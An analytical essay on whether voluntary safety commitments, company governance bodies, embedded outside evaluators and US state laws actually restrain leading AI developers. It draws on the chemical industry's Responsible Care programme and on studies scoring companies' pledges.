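The chemical industry is a good long-run test of voluntary pledges. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American opinion turned against the whole industry. Its main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Companies graded their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

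In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used federal emissions records from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by how poisonous it was. They compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business.

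Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the programme may not have worsened anyone's performance, but they found no evidence that it improved members' performance. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, and after 1989 mostly non-members began cutting theirs faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it.

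The companies most likely to join were large, well known or unusually heavy polluters. A well-known company suffers when its industry's reputation does, and a heavy polluter can use membership to deflect attention from its pollution. An AI frontrunner could have both motives for signing a pledge, so its signature is weak evidence of how it will behave.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which another scholar credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to a federal regulator with the power to close plants. It did so twice, and the regulator ordered one shutdown. The chemical industry later moved in the same direction, and by 2002 it had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*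 (2002). King concludes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance.

### How AI companies score on their pledges

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

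At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve that did against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House indicators met | Framework score |
| --- | --- | --- |
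| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

Among the companies only Wang and colleagues scored, IBM met 53% of the indicators, Salesforce 50% and Apple 13%. Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each met 37%. The study also lists Adobe at 37%, though its own averages imply 50%. The other frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded came from G42 (24%), xAI (16%), Magic (11%) and Naver (10%).

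Leaders score better than followers in both studies. OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in each, and Google is third in one and fifth in the other. Followers were also more likely to break the basic promise made in Seoul, which was to publish a framework. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one when Stelling and colleagues wrote, and none of the six had led the field.

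But these scores compare different companies at one time, so they cannot show what happens when a company takes the lead. Large developers also have more staff to write policies and more reason to publish them. Both studies give documents more weight than conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, despite having promised to share such results. Anthropic's 34% is for the version of its policy that still contained the promise to pause. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, although it never gave its safety team the computing power it had promised. It missed five indicators, including the one on empowering its trust and safety teams.

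Companies did best where disclosure helped them. All sixteen published what their models could do, which also advertises the models. The average score for protecting models from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, but then outsiders can't tell whether they kept the promise.

### Boards and trusts

A company can give some of its power to a body that does not profit from the company's success. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demanding test for such bodies. A named person must have the authority to stop a decision and have either used it or tested it in front of independent observers. The paper treats authority that has never been used or tested as only a claim.

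The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold special shares that let them elect some of its directors, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they would eventually choose a majority. In 2025 they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the board. The Trust can veto a model's release directly only if Anthropic defends the model as adding little to existing risk. To stop any other release, it would have to act through the directors it elects. The Trust has never publicly blocked a model or removed a director.

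The Trust's powers over safety reviews have grown along with Anthropic. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly, which matters because trustees who rely on news reports cannot object in time. But when Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. The board also had to consult the Trust before removing the promise to pause, and the removal went ahead.

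OpenAI's nonprofit has more formal power. After a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of the company but could appoint and dismiss all the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these safeguards before they let the restructuring proceed, so OpenAI cannot simply drop them. However, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so one board was unlikely to overrule the other. The committee has not publicly stopped a release.

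The best evidence on whether a board can restrain a leading developer is the OpenAI board's short-lived dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left. The board had the same legal power as when OpenAI was small, but the company's success had given staff and investors far more to lose if the board used it.

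### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave it many more owners who can lose money from a delay. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce that balance if together they own 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million worth of shares. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% of the company was worth $30 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. The listing therefore lets far more investors go to court, including any who think the company has neglected safety. But courts give directors a good deal of freedom in how they strike the balance, and people who own no shares cannot sue under this rule.

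Contracts may limit Anthropic more than its shareholders do. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that much of the computing power Anthropic has agreed to buy is for future years. Many of the bills will come due even if it has no new model to sell. A trustee who wanted a long pause would have to explain how the company could pay them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can discover a broken promise before a former employee reveals it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, permanently, and the right to publish without its editorial control, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Altman promised evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI the same day.

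The arrangements that followed were narrower, especially at OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun work and said evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings from what it publishes. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Two published details, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

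| Evaluator | Planned length | What it can see | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Permanent | Internal tools, with employee-like access | Its risk assessments, except some sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, some staff | Two reports, except some confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Its findings on how good those tests are |

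What Apollo can publish about OpenAI depends on the details of its rules. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that managers had ignored a failed test and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined, unless it found other evidence.

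Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but says it does not meet Altman's pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users. OpenAI was just behind Anthropic throughout, so it cut back its promise within three months without taking a clear lead.

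No law requires either company to keep its evaluators. OpenAI can let the pilots expire, and Anthropic could withdraw its promise of permanent access, though it would be hard to do so unnoticed. The evaluators also cannot stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

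Evaluators are most useful when someone can act on what they find, as was the case with the nuclear institute. They could also make promises between rivals easier to keep. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to check whether both are observing a common pause, if they let it use what it learns at each company for this purpose. A frontrunner with a large lead would have less use for such checks, because it could slow down safely without reassuring a rival.

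### What the state laws enforce

Three American states have turned parts of these voluntary practices into legal duties for developers with large revenues. The Paypers article *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares the laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | In force from | Main duties | Deadlines |
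| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | 15 days to report an incident, 30 days to publish and justify a changed framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | 72 hours to report an incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | An audit every year from 2028 |

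California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first one. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine is less than 0.2% of their revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A fixed fine therefore restrains a developer less as it grows, although the developer could also lose customers and government contracts if it is publicly found to have broken the law. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by allowing fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for the same company.

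The larger weakness of these laws is that they mostly enforce a framework that the company wrote and may rewrite. California could fine a developer that promised thirty days of outside testing and released a model after ten. But if the developer first changed the promise to ten days and published a justification in time, it would probably have complied. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework.

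When companies change the substance of their safety commitments, they usually weaken them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, three-quarters were weakened, removed or moved to a less binding document. In 64% of cases where a company published an account of its revision, readers could not tell from the account exactly what had changed. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Language models did most of the classification and Zhu resolved the disagreements, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the findings.

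Zhu found that 89% of the changes Anthropic and OpenAI made to existing commitments were for the worse, compared with 58% at Google and 63% at Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI combined. Anthropic and OpenAI are the two companies with the best-scoring frameworks, and their share may be the highest because they had promised more to begin with. Neither was clearly ahead at the time of the revisions Zhu traced, and the percentages exclude the 58 new commitments the two companies added.

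California's requirement that companies justify changes to their frameworks does not seem to have made them more open about revisions so far, though Zhu had only a few revisions to compare from before and after it took effect. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. That would help the auditors Illinois will require, because an auditor who reads only the current framework will not know what the company used to promise. But neither a list nor an audit would prevent a company from weakening its framework.

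A law that set the standard itself would remove that freedom. Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Amodei wants compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was more cautious. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who said the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court to block a model, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment. He argued that such a large power needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replies that some AI accidents could be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

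### Whether leaders want rules that shut out rivals

Economists have long been suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain rules that protect them from competition. Axios expected Amodei's proposals to bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

People have reason to suspect that safety rules favor whoever is already ahead, because many of these rules cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. A waiting period that applied to everyone would also tend to keep developers in the order they were in when it began.

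Supporters reply that the rules can exempt small companies, as New York's revenue threshold does. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. This answers the concern well for start-ups, but less well for a challenger just above the threshold, or for a company that gives its models away and has little revenue to pay for compliance.

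A rule can also reduce danger even if its sponsor profits from it. Compulsory tests for biological weapons risk would catch the same models whether Anthropic supported them from conscience or self-interest. A law is more durable than a pledge because the company that asked for it cannot repeal it alone when it becomes inconvenient. But a frontrunner with enough political influence may still get it weakened.

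The details of a proposal are better evidence of motive than the fact that a leader supports it. A federal law that overrode stricter state laws, as Anthropic's leaked draft would have done in part, could leave a leader with fewer restraints than before. Fines that rose with revenue would cost a successful leader far more than a small challenger, so a leader's support for them would be hard to explain as an attempt to shut out competition.
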